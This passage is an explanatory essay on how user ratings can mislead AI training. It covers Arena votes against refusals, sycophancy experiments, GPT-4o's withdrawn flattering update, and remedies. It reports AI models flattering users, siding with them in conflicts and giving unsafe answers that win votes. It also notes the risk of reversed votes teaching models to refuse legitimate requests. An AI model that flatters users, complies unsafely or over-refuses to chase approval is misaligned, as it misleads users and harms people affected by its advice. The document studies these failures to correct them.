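Visitors to LMArena, a public website now called Arena, type a prompt and vote between two models' replies. They tended to vote against refusals, while the labellers of HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal.

Self-labelling probably doesn't explain this difference, because HH-RLHF's labellers also judged replies in their own conversations. The two groups differed in their instructions, prompts and reasons for taking part, any of which could explain it. For example, a refusal may please a paid worker who typed a dangerous request to test the model, but it will annoy a visitor who wanted the answer.

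Movva and colleagues read the Arena examples in which the refusal feature was strongest. They found models correctly refusing toxic requests and losing to models that often produced unsafe content. These votes probably accurately reflected what the visitors wanted, but if a company trains a model on them, the model may give unsafe answers to everyone.

To test a remedy, the researchers reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these examples and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points, which is the paper's headline figure of 37%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the earlier 8.9% means the original votes had trained the reward model to score unsafe replies higher than safe ones. Its scores on other skills, such as mathematics, didn't change significantly.

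Reversing the votes also changed the ranking of chatbots on Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's Elo scale, enough to raise its expected win rate against an evenly matched model from 50% to about 66%. The original ranking had partly rewarded models for answering requests they should have refused.

The sustainability result in the table shows how a model could learn the wrong lesson from an accurate label. Three-quarters of that dataset's annotators were politically left-wing or centrist, so dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain their votes. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel and gets advice about her carbon footprint is right to choose the other reply. But a model trained on such choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

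The votes against clarifying questions may cause a similar problem. A chatbot that asks whether "I love morning classes" is sarcastic can give a better reply in its next message. If the user judges the question before seeing that reply, her vote reflects the nuisance of answering but not the benefit. Training on such votes would make the chatbot ask less often, even when users would later be glad it had asked.

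### Why flattery gets good ratings

Users may also reward a chatbot for taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested how often 11 language models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the writer in every post, but for 51% of the posts, on average, a model's answer was that the writer was not at fault.

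The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read a description of a conflict and imagined that they were the person asking for advice. They saw either a reply that took this person's side or one that agreed with the forum's readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's average ratings, compared with the other version:

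| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these quality ratings would be rewarding replies that made people less willing to apologise.

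This is strong evidence that people's immediate ratings can favour advice that hardens their position, because the researchers assigned the replies at random and found the same pattern in both experiments. It is weaker evidence of harm, because nobody judged whether the participants were at fault in their own conflicts. The 800 participants chose conflicts similar to ones in which the forum had blamed the writer, but some may still have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

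The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues suggest is one reason for its effect on people's willingness to apologise. Only the user rates the conversation, so the rating doesn't include the other person's opinion of it.

A 9% difference in ratings may seem too small to matter, but training can magnify a slight preference. Suppose users choose a flattering reply over a frank one 55% of the time. Under the usual formula, the reward model gives flattery a lead of 0.20 points. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to earn a high score while subtracting a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of such training is:

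new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(lead / β)

If the original model flatters users half the time, the result depends heavily on β:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Replies that flatter after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the company's model flatters users almost every time, even though users preferred frankness in 45% of their choices. This could happen even if every label were accurate, and collecting more labels wouldn't change the result.

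In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

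### Matching the remedy to the failure

The right remedy depends on why a label was bad. A user may have clicked without reading, recorded a wish that soon passed, or accurately reported a preference that does harm once a model learns to satisfy it. A company could often distinguish these cases by inviting a small sample of users to judge the same replies again:

| Problem with the label | Asked again a few minutes later | Asked again next month |
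|---|---|---|
| Careless | Often changes | Often changes |
| Passing wish | Usually the same | Often changes |
| Accurate but harmful to train on | Usually the same | Usually the same |

Filtering by attentiveness deals only with careless labels. It wouldn't remove the votes against refusals, because the visitors who cast them may have read both replies closely. It could also make flattery worse. If careless users choose at random and attentive ones prefer flattery 60% of the time, removing the careless users raises the share of labels that favor flattery.

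A company can delay the rating so that it depends less on passing wishes. Someone who asked a chatbot about a quarrel could judge its advice a week later, after she has apologised or decided not to. The experiments on sycophancy collected ratings straight after the conversation, so they can't show whether people would still prefer the flattering advice a week later. But fewer people will answer after a delay, and those who do may misremember what they thought at the time. If the advice persuaded the user not to apologise, she may also never find out that an apology would have ended the quarrel.

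A company can also ask people directly about their reflective wishes. In the video example, it could ask the woman how many videos she had wanted to watch. If she says eight, she got what she wanted. If she says five, the other three were probably the result of habit-forming content, and the formula gives p = 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys mainly to check whether engagement is a safe guide, because companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks. They also warn against simply minimising the time people regret, since an app that nobody uses would meet that goal.

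The Twitter audit is the best evidence here that asking people what they want can change what a system shows them. It found that ranking posts by users' answers reduced anger but also removed opposing views. Asking users what they want on reflection can correct for their impulsive behaviour while leaving their considered biases in place.

When a label is accurate but harmful to train on, someone other than the user has to notice the harm. The most direct evidence for this kind of outside review comes from Movva and colleagues, who reversed 1,000 votes and made their reward model safer without a measurable loss elsewhere. They did not test a chatbot trained with that reward model. Reviewers can also reverse too many votes. If a nurse asks about a dangerous dose and votes against a refusal, reversing her vote teaches the model to refuse other nurses who ask. The researchers limited this risk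 by reading examples first and reversing only the votes where the refusal feature was strongest.

A more cautious option is to let users' ratings control only low-risk features such as format, much as Gârbacea proposed. In the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues estimated that most annotators preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only this feature for each person improved predictions of their choices by up to about one percentage point on a standard measure of accuracy after 16 conversations. The gain is small, but giving a user the wrong format does little harm.
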